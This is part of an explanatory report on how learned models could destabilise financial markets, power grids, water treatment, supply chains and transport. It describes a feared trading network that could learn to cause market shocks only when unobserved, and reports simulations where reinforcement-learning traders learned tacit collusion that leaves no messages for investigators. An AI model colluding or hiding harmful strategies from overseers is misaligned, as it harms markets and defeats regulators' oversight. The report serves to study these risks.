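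Val suffers when a market suddenly changes, but Flo can profit. Hall worried that a network rewarded only for profit would then learn to make such changes larger or more frequent. It would have no opportunity to do this on ordinary days, so its managers could watch it for years without seeing the behaviour. Human traders can have the same incentive, and regulators respond with rules against market abuse. Hall was cautiously optimistic that developers could train a network to respect those rules, but he wanted tests to establish that it valued compliance and was not simply avoiding detection. AFM adds that later training can weaken such safeguards.

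Hall returned to the subject in November 2026, warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, as Jakubowski reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Liquidity is the ease with which people can trade without moving the price. The experiments on collusion are the clearest evidence for this warning.

### Speculators that learn to hold back

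Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, worked out when speculators with private information could collude, then ran simulations in which reinforcement-learning algorithms replaced the speculators. Nobody told the algorithms to cooperate, and they could not exchange messages.

A simplified case shows how two speculators can earn more if both hold back. Both know that an asset is worth £10 more than its price, and each unit that either of them buys raises the price by £1. If each buys 2.5 units, the price rises by £5 and each earns £12.50. Either could earn £14.06 by buying 3.75 units instead, which would leave the other with £9.38. If both pursue their own interest, they end up buying about 3.33 units each and earning only £11.11 each.

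Repeated trading can make collusion possible. Dou and colleagues found that algorithms learned to collude in two ways, depending on the amount of random trading, or noise. With little noise, the algorithms could infer from the price whether a rival had bought too much. They learned to trade cautiously while prices stayed within the expected range and aggressively after a price that suggested cheating. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, and it makes cheating unprofitable because a period of low profits follows.

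When there was a lot of noise, the algorithms could not tell from the price what a rival had done, but they still avoided trading aggressively because of a flaw in how they learned. Aggressive trading sometimes loses money through bad luck, and an algorithm that abandons it after a few losses does not collect enough results to learn that it is profitable on average. When all the algorithms make this mistake, they all earn more than they would under competition.

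According to Hall's summary, the profits in some conditions came close to those of a perfect cartel, while prices carried less information and the market became less liquid. In the simplified case, competing speculators bring the price to within £3.33 of the asset's value, while colluding ones stop £5 short. AFM notes that tacit collusion may appear to steady a market in the short term. But thin trading is dangerous mainly when a shock comes from outside, because each forced sale then moves the price further.

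FMSB argues that the risk is in principle no different from that of two human traders colluding. The incentive is the same, but investigators of human collusion can look for messages and ask about intentions. With learning systems they would find neither, because the learned strategy would exist only as numbers that make cautious trades score higher than aggressive ones.

The result may not hold in a market with many traders, because the gain from cheating grows with their number. In the simplified case, cheating raises a speculator's profit by about an eighth. If ten speculators shared the same restrained total, each would earn £2.50, and one that cheated could earn £7.56. Collusion is therefore most plausible where a few firms dominate, and AFM worries that the cost of computing power and data is concentrating AI-driven trading in a few firms.

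### Planning around trend followers

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, later work from Wharton, examines speculators that plan further ahead, choosing an action partly for how it will change the conditions they face later. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) attributes the research to Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein, two of the economists behind the collusion study.

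The model has a small number of informed speculators, investors who buy after prices rise and sell after prices fall, and arbitrageurs who would correct a wrong price but have limited means. The speculators may trade aggressively together to create a bubble or push the price below its true value, and then unwind their positions together at a profit.

Speculators can profit from trend followers even when there is no news about the asset. Suppose it is worth £100, and each unit of net buying raises the price by £1. Speculators buy four units at an average of £102, which raises the price to £104. Trend followers see the rise and buy six units the next day, four of them from the speculators. Net buying is therefore two units, which raises the price to £106, and the average sale price is £105. The speculators make £12. When the price returns to £100, the trend followers have lost £30. The other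 £18 goes to the traders who sold the first four units to the speculators (£8) and the last two to the trend followers (£10).

Arbitrageurs with enough capital would prevent this by selling heavily at £104. The speculators also need each other, since one buying alone may not move the price far enough to attract followers, and one that sells early spoils the exit for the others. The ability to coordinate without communicating therefore matters. The planning model gives a motive for doing what Hall feared Flo might do, but it does not show that any system in use has acted on that motive.

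Language models could become trend followers too. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) placed language-model agents in a simulated auction market and found that they expected recent price movements to continue. The agents also showed a strong disposition effect, the human tendency to sell investments that have gained and keep those that have lost. Their market reproduced patterns from well-known 1980s experiments with people, such as more trading when there was more disagreement, and excess demand that predicted later prices. Replacing human investors with these agents would not remove the behaviour that a planning speculator exploits.

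### Two kinds of learner in a run on a fund

Anand and colleagues tested whether the type of AI affects stability. They built a game in which investors in a mutual fund decide whether to redeem their shares for cash. If enough investors redeem, those who stay can lose money, as in a bank run. When the economy is very weak, the fund fails whatever the investors do. When it is strong enough, the fund survives even if everybody leaves, so nobody has a good reason to redeem. In between, it makes sense for each investor to do what the others do.

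Some of the simulated investors used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learner estimates the reward from each action, usually chooses the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another, and moves its estimates towards the results. Basic Q-learning stores these estimates in a table rather than a neural network. The other investors were language models that reasoned about a description of the situation.

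All the Q-learners redeemed, even when the economy was strong and the fund was safe from a run. The language models never redeemed when the economy was strong, but when it was in the middle range, some redeemed and others did not, with no predictable pattern.

Anand and colleagues trace the Q-learners' behaviour to the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. Suppose that redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 1.2 nine times in ten and nothing the tenth time, when there is a default. Staying pays more on average, at 1.08. If a learner starts with this average as its estimate and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new result, a single default lowers the estimate to 0.972, and redeeming looks better. Two good results would lift the estimate above 1 again, but the learner now rarely stays, so it rarely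 gets them.

The same kind of mistake helped the speculators in a noisy market, because holding back happened to raise everyone's profits, but it hurt everyone in the fund. The same rule may produce a cartel in one market and a run in another, so an operator can't judge a learning system's coordination from its results in one setting.

The language models had no such experience to learn from. They split because economic theory allows two outcomes in the middle range, and identical models with identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do. Another language model identified these beliefs by reading the investors' written reasoning, which is an unreliable record of how a model reached its answer. In a second experiment, which does not depend on that record, each language model received its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy. The models converged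 on the same action, as theory predicts, while the Q-learners did not respond to the information.

### Will AI traders behave alike?

Hall expected correlation to grow over the medium term because he thought nobody would have a financial reason to fund alternatives once firms agreed on the best way to build a trading model. He admitted that this was an intuition. New models might add variety before reducing it, and networks could remain diverse if their developers used different data, settings and time horizons.

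Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the same concern in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*. The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026) quotes her as saying that AI agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all respond in the same way to similar prompts. In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee noted that such effects could arise even when each system pursues its intended objective, according to Business Quarter.

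In the ECB experiment, identical language models with identical prompts did not act alike, so a shared supplier does not guarantee herding. But private information, which should have made their behaviour more varied, made it more alike. Anand and colleagues also treat the unpredictable split between models as a danger in itself, whereas Hall regards disagreement as protection. Both can be right, because disagreement limits how far one shock can spread but also makes the size of a run harder to forecast.

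Similarity between networks may also be invisible until a crisis. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (Qiu and Han, 2026) separates a network's forecast from its representation, the set of features it converts raw market data into. Two networks with the same features can weigh them differently and so produce different forecasts on most days.

Comparing networks' forecasts on calm days may not reveal whether they will sell together in a crash. Suppose two networks both compute the price trend and the balance of buy and sell orders from market data, but the first bases its forecast on the trend and the second on the balance. In another pair, the first network also uses the trend, but the second uses company earnings, which its partner does not compute. On calm days every feature is +1 or −1 at random, so the forecasts in each pair agree half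 the time, and comparing them cannot distinguish one pair from the other. Then a crash takes both the trend and the balance to −6 while earnings stay at +1. The first pair forecasts −6 and −6, and both networks sell. The second pair forecasts −6 and +1, so one of them may buy.

Qiu and Han propose an experiment in which they would create many groups of simulated traders and pick two to compare. The traders' forecasts would differ by nearly the same average amount in both groups (within 5%), but their representations would be much more alike in one group than in the other. Both groups would trade through a calm period and then a series of large shocks. Qiu and Han expect that the groups will behave similarly at first, but that the traders with shared representations will then sell together and suffer larger crashes. They also expect the danger to begin before the networks become identical.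 Their draft gives the theory and design but no simulation results, so the idea remains a hypothesis.

Networks with different forecasts can still sell together because of their risk controls. Hall notes that similar stop-loss rules, which close a position after a set loss, can trigger correlated selling. This seems the most secure part of the argument that similarity between trading systems is dangerous, because it doesn't depend on what the networks learn. Firms have shown some commercial caution. JP Morgan gave up a deep network for currency orders, and Hall understood that firms were using deep learning to find signals and then trading on them through more predictable algorithms. But this caution is only limited reassurance, because firms have reason to protect themselves from their own losses, and the stop-losses they use to do so add to the selling that everyone else faces.

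The simulations are limited to one fund or a simple market, with few types of trader and rules that stay the same while the algorithms learn. In real markets, competitors arrive and leave, firms retrain their models, and an exchange or a supervisor can intervene, so a price-trigger strategy that takes many rounds to learn may never settle. The experiments establish that harmful coordination can emerge without instructions, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would happen.

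Central banks are trying to narrow that gap. The Bank of England told Parliament in April 2026 that it was running simulations to test for herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In June the Bank for International Settlements launched *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and the Deutsche Bundesbank, to observe language-model agents managing portfolios in a simulated market. The project should show more about how current models interact, although only in a simulation.

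### What real markets show

Real market data show very little evidence of such instability so far. The journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee on 15 October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets. Hall added that it would watch for herding and for closer links between important areas such as government bond trading. His warning thirteen months later was about what autonomous agents could do, so it does not contradict his earlier assessment. In November 2026 the Financial Policy Committee still considered that the use of AI agents in systemically important financial functions was limited.

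AFM's closest example of synchronised trading comes from April 2025. An X account with just over 1,100 followers falsely claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500 swung from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4%. Trillions of dollars in market value appeared and vanished before the White House denied the rumour. AFM presents this as a feedback loop in which trading models took in the false claim and reinforced each other's reactions.

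The episode shows how quickly one false input can move a whole market. It is weaker evidence about neural networks, because human traders had every reason to buy on the same rumour, and a simple program that searches headlines for keywords could have done so too. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need to know which systems placed the orders and what information each had received. AFM warns that this record can become less complete as trading systems combine more data sources and continue to learn. The lack of a documented crash caused by neural networks is therefore only somewhat reassuring about their present use, since none would be documented if investigators could not tell such a crash from any other.

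## How learned models can fail in electricity, water and goods supply

Power companies mostly use learned models to forecast and advise, while people or conventional programs control the flow of electricity. Investigators do not appear to have publicly traced any large power cut to a neural network. The evidence that a neural network could harm a power grid comes from simulations, and the case that one could harm a water supply rests mostly on argument. In goods supply, some forecasting models did fail when demand changed suddenly in 2020.

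### What is in use and what is on trial

ERCOT, which manages 90% of the electricity load in Texas, had two learned forecasting tools in service, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One predicts how much energy the state's batteries hold, and the other predicts how much electricity large customers with flexible demand will use, both up to a week ahead. Most of the models in these tools are combinations of decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. ERCOT adds a neural network for some kinds of extreme weather, where past data are likely to be scarcest.

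A tool for finding errors in market prices was still in development. Most of these errors came from wrong data fed into the program that dispatches power stations, and some could go undetected by the existing rule-based checks for over six months. Other uses had only been proposed, including faster calculation of safe, cheap generator settings and language models to advise operators in an emergency, for instance on disconnecting some customers to save the rest of the grid.

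Utilities use deep learning to forecast load and weather, manage trees near power lines and coordinate customers' devices, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. On 17 September 2026, New York's regulator gave electricity, gas and water companies 60 days to list every use of AI. Its order named "functional brittleness" among the risks but did not report a failure. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, October 2026) reported that utilities were using AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, but that uneven or unauditable results were holding back wider use.

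Developers now aim to bring AI tools into grid control rooms. Larson (2026) reported in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. ERCOT is working on machine learning with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Walton's *Machine Learning Curves* (2026).

Grids have long used conventional closed-loop control. A program called automatic generation control adjusts the output of power stations to hold the grid's frequency steady, without a person approving each change. None of the uses that ERCOT or the New York utilities describe gives a neural network comparable authority over a transmission grid.

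Control-room staff are one reason for the slow pace. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) describes them as traditionally hesitant about new automation and says they will accept it only if they can take manual control. The same report says assistants are attractive because a major disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms. An assistant that summarised those alarms wrongly could do harm even if it could not operate any switches, because the operator would act on the summary.

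### A power-flow network that is right on average

A power-flow calculation works out the voltage at each junction (bus) of a grid and the power on each line. Operators repeat it constantly, because a grid must survive the loss of any one line or generator, and each possible loss needs its own calculation. An optimal power-flow calculation also chooses the cheapest generator settings that keep every line and voltage within limits. A neural network trained on solved examples can imitate these calculations quickly. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) describes one type of network that ran between 6,780 and 60,397 times as fast as a conventional solver.

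Training reduces the network's average error over thousands of cases, and one case with a badly overloaded line barely changes that average. Testing is unlikely to reveal the problem if the test cases come from the same source as the training cases. When that rare case occurs on the real grid, the network recommends settings that put too much power on one line. If the line then fails, its power moves to neighbouring lines, as in Ohio in 2003. A conventional power-flow check would catch the overload before the settings went out, so the danger is greatest where the operator skips that check to save time.

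Small voltage errors can become large errors in current. The current in a line is the voltage difference between its ends divided by the line's impedance (its opposition to current), so the error is largest in lines with very low impedance. Giraud and colleagues give the example of a line with an impedance of 0.0002, in units where 1 is the grid's reference value. In that line, a voltage error of 0.01, or 1%, becomes a current error of about 50 times the reference current.

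Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, measured how much ordinary testing misses. They trained small networks on a simplified optimal power flow calculation, with each load anywhere between 60% and 100% of its maximum. They recorded the largest line overload among all 100,000 solved examples, then calculated the largest possible for any loads in that range. Each unit in these networks outputs either zero or the sum it has computed, so a programmer can rewrite the network as linear equations with one on-or-off choice per unit. A solver can then prove that no input in the range gives a worse overload.

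| Simulated grid | Average overload on the worst line, test cases | Largest overload in 100,000 cases | Largest possible overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | 1.0 MW | 37.2 MW | 120.0 MW |
| 57 buses | 0 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW |
| 118 buses | 1.4 MW | 15.6 MW | 510.8 MW |
| 162 buses | 2.1 MW | 180.0 MW | 974.1 MW |
| 300 buses | 96.1 MW | 692.7 MW | 3,449.3 MW |

On the 118-bus grid, the largest possible overload was almost 33 times the largest in the examples. The worst inputs lay at the edge of the training range, which helps explain why sampling missed them. That grid has 99 loads, so there are 2⁹⁹ (about 6 × 10²⁹) ways to set every load to its minimum or maximum, and 100,000 samples cover practically none of them. On the 57-bus grid, the same method proved that no line could be overloaded.

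These figures don't measure how likely the worst cases are. Neighbouring towns tend to use more electricity at the same times, so one may never be at its maximum while the next is at its minimum. A heatwave that pushes every load towards its maximum is much more plausible. Venzke and colleagues also found that training a network on a wider range of loads than it will meet in use partly remedies the problem. On three of the grids, restricting the loads to between 68% and 92% cut every worst case to less than a fifth of its original size.

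Giraud and colleagues took this further by including the worst case in training, using the full power-flow equations and grids of up to 793 buses. On the 118-bus grid, their ordinary voltage-predicting network overloaded no line in 5,000 test cases, but they could prove only that any excess would stay below 8.25 on their scale. Training against the worst case lowered that limit to 0.61. On the largest grid, the guaranteed limit on how far voltages could stray outside the permitted range fell from 53 times the nominal voltage to 0.35 times. The figure of 53 mostly reflects a loose proof, because the search stopped after five minutes, and nobody should expect such a voltage. But they accept that even 0.35 may be too high for general use.

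Newer models have a related weakness. *Physics-Informed but Not Physics-Consistent* (Kim, Conrad and colleagues, 2026) tested four on a simulated British grid with 2,224 buses, or connection points. The most accurate had a typical voltage error below 1%, but its voltages implied power flows that did not balance. The average discrepancy at a bus was about 9 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a unit close to the megawatt), and the largest was nearly 2,000 MVA, comparable to the output of a large power station. Three of the four did worse on average than a baseline that ignored current conditions and always gave each bus its usual voltage. Kim and colleagues trained the models from scratch and adapted two of them from a related task, so the models' original developers might get better results.

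The pattern of the errors matters as well as their size. If a model puts the voltage 1% too high at both ends of a line, the voltage difference hardly changes, but an error at only one end can badly distort the calculated flow. Kim and colleagues removed error patterns unlike anything in the training solutions, which cut the most accurate model's largest discrepancy to about 500 MVA. When they retested one of the corrected models with one or two lines removed from the simulated grid, its average results stayed close to normal but its isolated worst errors grew. Operators most need the calculation just after losing a line, and they could not tell from average accuracy that it had become less dependable.

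A transparent method can fail in the same way. In *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, Manoharan (2026) tested a quick linear formula that decides which possible line losses need a full calculation. The target was for at most 15% of the skipped cases to overload a line. When loading grew heavier than in the historical data, 50–86% did so on two of three simulated grids. A learned controller could itself cause such a shift by steering the grid into states that human operators used to avoid. Manoharan proposes running full calculations on a random sample each time and skipping only as many cases as the results justify. This avoided 29–75% of the full calculations. The method limits the share of dangerous cases among those skipped, but does not guarantee that each one is safe.

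### When a forecast drifts and reserves run short

Grid operators schedule spare generation, called reserve, to cover breakdowns and forecast errors. If forecast errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 500 MW, and the operator holds 1,500 MW of reserve, demand exceeds the forecast by more than the reserve in about 0.13% of hours, or 12 hours a year.

Now suppose data centres and electric heating spread faster than the training data reflect, so that the network forecasts demand 500 MW too low on average. Covering that bias uses up a third of the reserve, leaving only 1,000 MW for random errors. Shortfalls occur in 2.3% of hours, or about 200 hours a year. The average size of the forecast error, which a monitoring screen might show, rises much less, from about 400 MW to 580 MW. Staff could easily mistake that for a bad season.

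The reserve may not adjust by itself. ERCOT calculates its need for reserves and similar services once a year, and acknowledges that this can sometimes underestimate what reliability requires. Once a shortfall appears, a power station that takes hours to start cannot help. Operators can still import power or pay customers to use less, so most shortfalls would not cause a blackout. The serious danger is that a large generator fails in the same hour. A neural network that overestimated the energy in batteries would cause a similar problem, because the operator would be counting on reserve that ran out early.

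The numbers in this argument are invented, and the argument applies to any forecast. A neural network makes a forecast harder to fix, because it has no single weight for, say, cold weather that an engineer could correct. ERCOT expects to retune its models continuously because the grid changes so quickly.

### Many devices, one signal

A single home battery is too small to matter to a national grid, and even a large number of them are harmless if they act independently. For example, if 100,000 batteries could each supply 5 kW and each was as likely to be on as off at any moment, their total output would typically stray from its average by only about 0.8 MW. If they all switched on together, output would jump by 500 MW, or by 1,000 MW if they went from charging to discharging.

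How fast the grid's frequency moves depends on the energy stored in its spinning generators. The initial rate of change is

rate = *P* × *f* / (2*E*)

where *P* is the step in power, *f* the normal frequency and *E* the stored energy. On a 50 Hz grid with 100,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy, a 500 MW step moves the frequency by 0.125 Hz per second. With 20,000 megawatt-seconds, as a smaller grid with a lot of solar power might have, the rate is 0.625 Hz per second. The same 500 MW spread over ten minutes is less than 1 MW per second, which ordinary control can follow easily.

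Synchronised changes in electricity supply and demand already happen without learned models. Europe's grid frequency regularly deviates around the start of the hour, when many generators change output together to follow the market schedule. In Texas, some large customers cut their consumption when they expect one of the four summer peaks that determine their transmission charges, and ERCOT has proposed using machine learning to detect these cuts.

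Learned controllers could synchronise without a common command. If batteries from one manufacturer share a forecasting network, they may all pick the same half-hour as the cheapest time to charge. Their charging then raises the price, and after retraining they may all move to another half-hour, like the drivers in the earlier navigation app example. No single battery would look faulty. British rules for home car chargers already require a random delay of up to ten minutes, which helps whatever the cause of the synchronisation. For learned battery controllers, the danger is so far theoretical, though supported by arithmetic.

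### How a waterworks can drift while every alarm stays quiet

Water failures usually give operators more time to respond than electricity failures, but slow failures are easier to miss. In a hypothetical treatment works, a neural network sets the chlorine dose to keep the concentration at 1.0 milligram per litre, a sensor measures the result, and an alarm sounds if the reading leaves a safe band. If the sensor begins to read 1% higher each week, the network lowers the dose to hold the reading at 1.0, as designed. The screen still shows 1.0, but the true concentration is 0.77 after half a year and 0.60 after a year. The alarm doesn't sound because it depends on the same reading that the network holds at 1.0.

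A conventional controller would make the same mistake. Engineers might therefore add a learned anomaly detector to monitor the whole process. One common type, the autoencoder, compresses a set of readings and tries to reconstruct them. It raises an alarm when the reconstruction is poor, which suggests that the readings do not fit the patterns it learned. It could detect that the plant was using less chlorine than usual for the amount of water.

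Retraining can take that protection away. Engineers retrain a detector to prevent false alarms when the seasons or the water source change, but this can also make it treat a slow fault as normal. Suppose the detector compares the current dose with the average of the previous four weeks and reports any difference above 5%. If the dose falls by about 1% a week, it is always about 2.5% below the recent average and never triggers a report. If the detector used a fixed record from the first week instead, it would report the fall in the sixth week.

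The same thing can happen to a learned model of the process. If the model predicts the chlorine level from the dose, flow and temperature, each retraining on the faulty sensor's readings teaches it that a smaller dose now produces the same level. The controller, the model and the detector then agree because all three rely on the same sensor. Testing a water sample in a laboratory would expose the error. This example is hypothetical and does not describe a known incident.

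### From the shock of 2020 to the factory

Models that forecast demand for goods faced a severe distribution shift in early 2020, when households suddenly bought masks, disinfectant and toilet paper in quantities that no one could have predicted from recent sales. Will Douglas Heaven reported in *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models* (2020) that a supplier of sauces and condiments in India needed help because bulk orders had broken its automated stock system, whose forecasts no longer matched what was selling. This was a failure of a learned forecast, though the article does not establish that a neural network produced it.

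The obvious remedy, a model that adapts faster, can make matters worse further up the supply chain. For example, suppliers in a chain of a shop, a wholesaler and a factory might each keep two weeks of expected sales in stock. Each expects next week's orders to equal this week's, and deliveries arrive before the next week begins. The shop's sales are steady at 100 boxes a week, then rise permanently to 110.

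| Week | Shop sales | Shop orders from wholesaler | Wholesaler orders from factory | Factory makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 130 | 190 | 370 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 70 | 0 |

The shop orders 110 boxes to replace what it sold and another 20 to raise its stock from 200 to 220. The wholesaler sees orders rise by 30 boxes, treats the whole increase as a rise in demand, and adds 60 boxes to its own stock. At the factory, a 10% rise in sales has become a 270% rise in production, and a week later production stops. Economists call this the bullwhip effect.

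In this example, each stage multiplies the first change by 1 + 2*a*, where *a* is the share of a surprise that the forecast treats as lasting. The table uses *a* = 1, so the change triples at every stage. With *a* = 0.2, the change grows by a factor of only 1.4 at each stage, and the factory makes 127 boxes in the second week instead of 370. But with *a* this low, the forecast takes about five weeks to adjust to two-thirds of a lasting change, which would have left shelves empty in 2020. A better network could in principle distinguish panic buying from a lasting rise, but in 2020 it would have had few comparable examples to learn from.

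Firms can weaken the effect by sharing sales figures, so that the factory bases its forecasts on the 110 boxes sold rather than the 190 ordered. But if the firms also all bought the same forecasting model, its mistakes would affect every stage at once.

### Language models that place orders

Unlike a forecasting model, an ordering agent spends money itself. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson gave language-model agents a simulated vending machine and $500. The agents had to find suppliers, order stock by e-mail, set prices and pay a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, and Claude did better on average than the human who tried the same task. But every model had runs that failed after it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. Some agents assumed that goods had arrived because the delivery date had come, tried to stock items that were not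 there, and never recovered.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed stock and prices in a real office shop for about a month, and the shop lost money. An employee's request for a tungsten cube, apparently a joke, was weak evidence of demand, but the model began stocking speciality metal goods and placed a large order for metal cubes. It sold them for less than it had paid, which caused its steepest loss.

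Both experiments used models well over a year old, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes. Neither tested a chain of agents ordering from one another, so they don't measure how errors would grow between firms. In an earlier simulation, *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* (2022), Oroojlooyjadid, Nazari and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning player for a classroom exercise in which four players run a supply chain and usually produce a bullwhip. The result gives some reason for optimism, because the trained player did better than a standard ordering rule when the other players ordered as people tend to. It had learned to compensate for its partners' habits, so a similar model would help a real firm only while those habits lasted.

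## How learned models can fail in road, rail and air transport

Driverless cars already carry passengers on public roads, so researchers can study real accidents as well as simulations. Official investigators and the companies have described several of these accidents in detail. In some, hand-written rules did as much harm as anything a network had learned. Railways and airlines have given learned models much less authority.

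### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide street in Tempe, Arizona. ATG's software was driving, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, obtained the software's records, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), sets out the software's output almost moment by moment.

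The software combined data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of objects with that label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along it. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary.

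| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
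| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm, plan to slow gradually |

Whenever the software changed its label for the woman, it discarded her earlier positions. It could not work out her speed or direction from a single position, so it treated her as a new object with no known movement. The software tracked her for more than five seconds as she walked across the road, but never correctly predicted her path.

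ATG had also restricted emergency braking because it feared false alarms. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or building up the brakes faster than 5 metres per second cubed, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, without alerting the employee. After that second, if braking within those limits could not prevent a crash, the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. The car hit her at 39 mph.

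A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the lost motion history mattered more than the suppressed braking. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from her. Even if it had braked immediately within ATG's limits, it would have hit her at about 35 mph, because the braking could build up only slowly. If the software had predicted 2.5 seconds before impact that she would walk into the car's lane, the car would have had about 48 metres left and could have stopped in 42 under the same limits.

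Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever ATG's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the crash and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the others. The remaining safeguard was the employee, who was alone because ATG had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. She looked down for five of the last six seconds before impact. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her distraction by her phone, and it also blamed ATG for failing to guard against such lapses.

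### How much the investigators could explain

The NTSB could explain the parts of the failure that came from written rules. One rule discarded the motion history, another treated unknown objects as stationary, and a third suppressed braking. The NTSB also found that the system did not label her a pedestrian because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The changing labels are harder to explain. The records show that the label alternated between "vehicle" and "other" several times in about a second, but not what in the lidar data caused each change. Classifiers of this kind are normally trained on data, and the NTSB's account reports the classifier's output without explaining how the classifier produced it.

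ATG repaired the system without that answer. It changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions even when the label changes, to allow for people crossing anywhere, and to brake at once in an emergency. ATG then simulated the crash with the new software, which correctly labelled the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. ATG ran this test itself, tested several changes together, and used a crash its engineers already knew. The simulation shows that the new version would have prevented this death, but it is weaker evidence of how the software would respond to other people in other positions.

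Investigators largely learned how to prevent a recurrence because much of the system around the classifier consisted of rules that people could read. If a single network had turned the sensor data directly into steering and braking, there would have been no separate label or predicted path to put in the table.

### How a power cut reached the roads

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road.

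Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the software sometimes also asked a remote employee to confirm that it was safe to proceed, a precaution Waymo had introduced when its fleet was small. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after a power outage began, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the first day, but that a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog. The cars coped well at first, but requests built up as the outage lasted into the evening, a Waymo product director told city officials, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

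*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing almost 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The city's transportation authority (SFCTA) wrote of more than 1,500 stalled taxis. Both figures probably come from the same count, and one car could account for several stoppages. The authority's summary of a March 2026 hearing, *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, adds that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. One of these was the substation fire itself, so a failure that had spread from the electricity network to the roads then hindered the network's repair.

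The same shortage of staff slowed the rescue. City dispatchers called Waymo's line for emergency services 31 times, and in one case waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Some taxis also blocked others. Stanford CIS pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

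Waymo diagnosed the backlog quickly because its main cause was a policy people had chosen. Its account does not explain why the software crossed thousands of dark junctions unaided and requested help at others. At the hearing the company also declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote staff it had for each car. The remedy is an update that gives every car information about regional power cuts. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much it would reduce requests in another outage.

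### The queue for remote help

Such a policy can work for years and then collapse within minutes when requests surge. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request for help an hour, and each request takes a helper one minute. That is 1,000 minutes of work an hour, or enough for about 17 helpers. A company might employ 20, because requests don't arrive evenly. If a power cut then raises the rate to ten requests per car per hour, the company would need about 167.

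With only 20 helpers, the fleet soon spends most of its time waiting. Together, the helpers can answer 20 requests a minute. A car that needs help after every six minutes of driving takes 50 minutes to complete a cycle of 6 minutes of driving, 43 of waiting and 1 of help. At any moment, about 860 of the 1,000 cars are waiting, 20 are receiving help and 120 are moving. Ten minutes after the rate rises, about 700 cars have already stopped.

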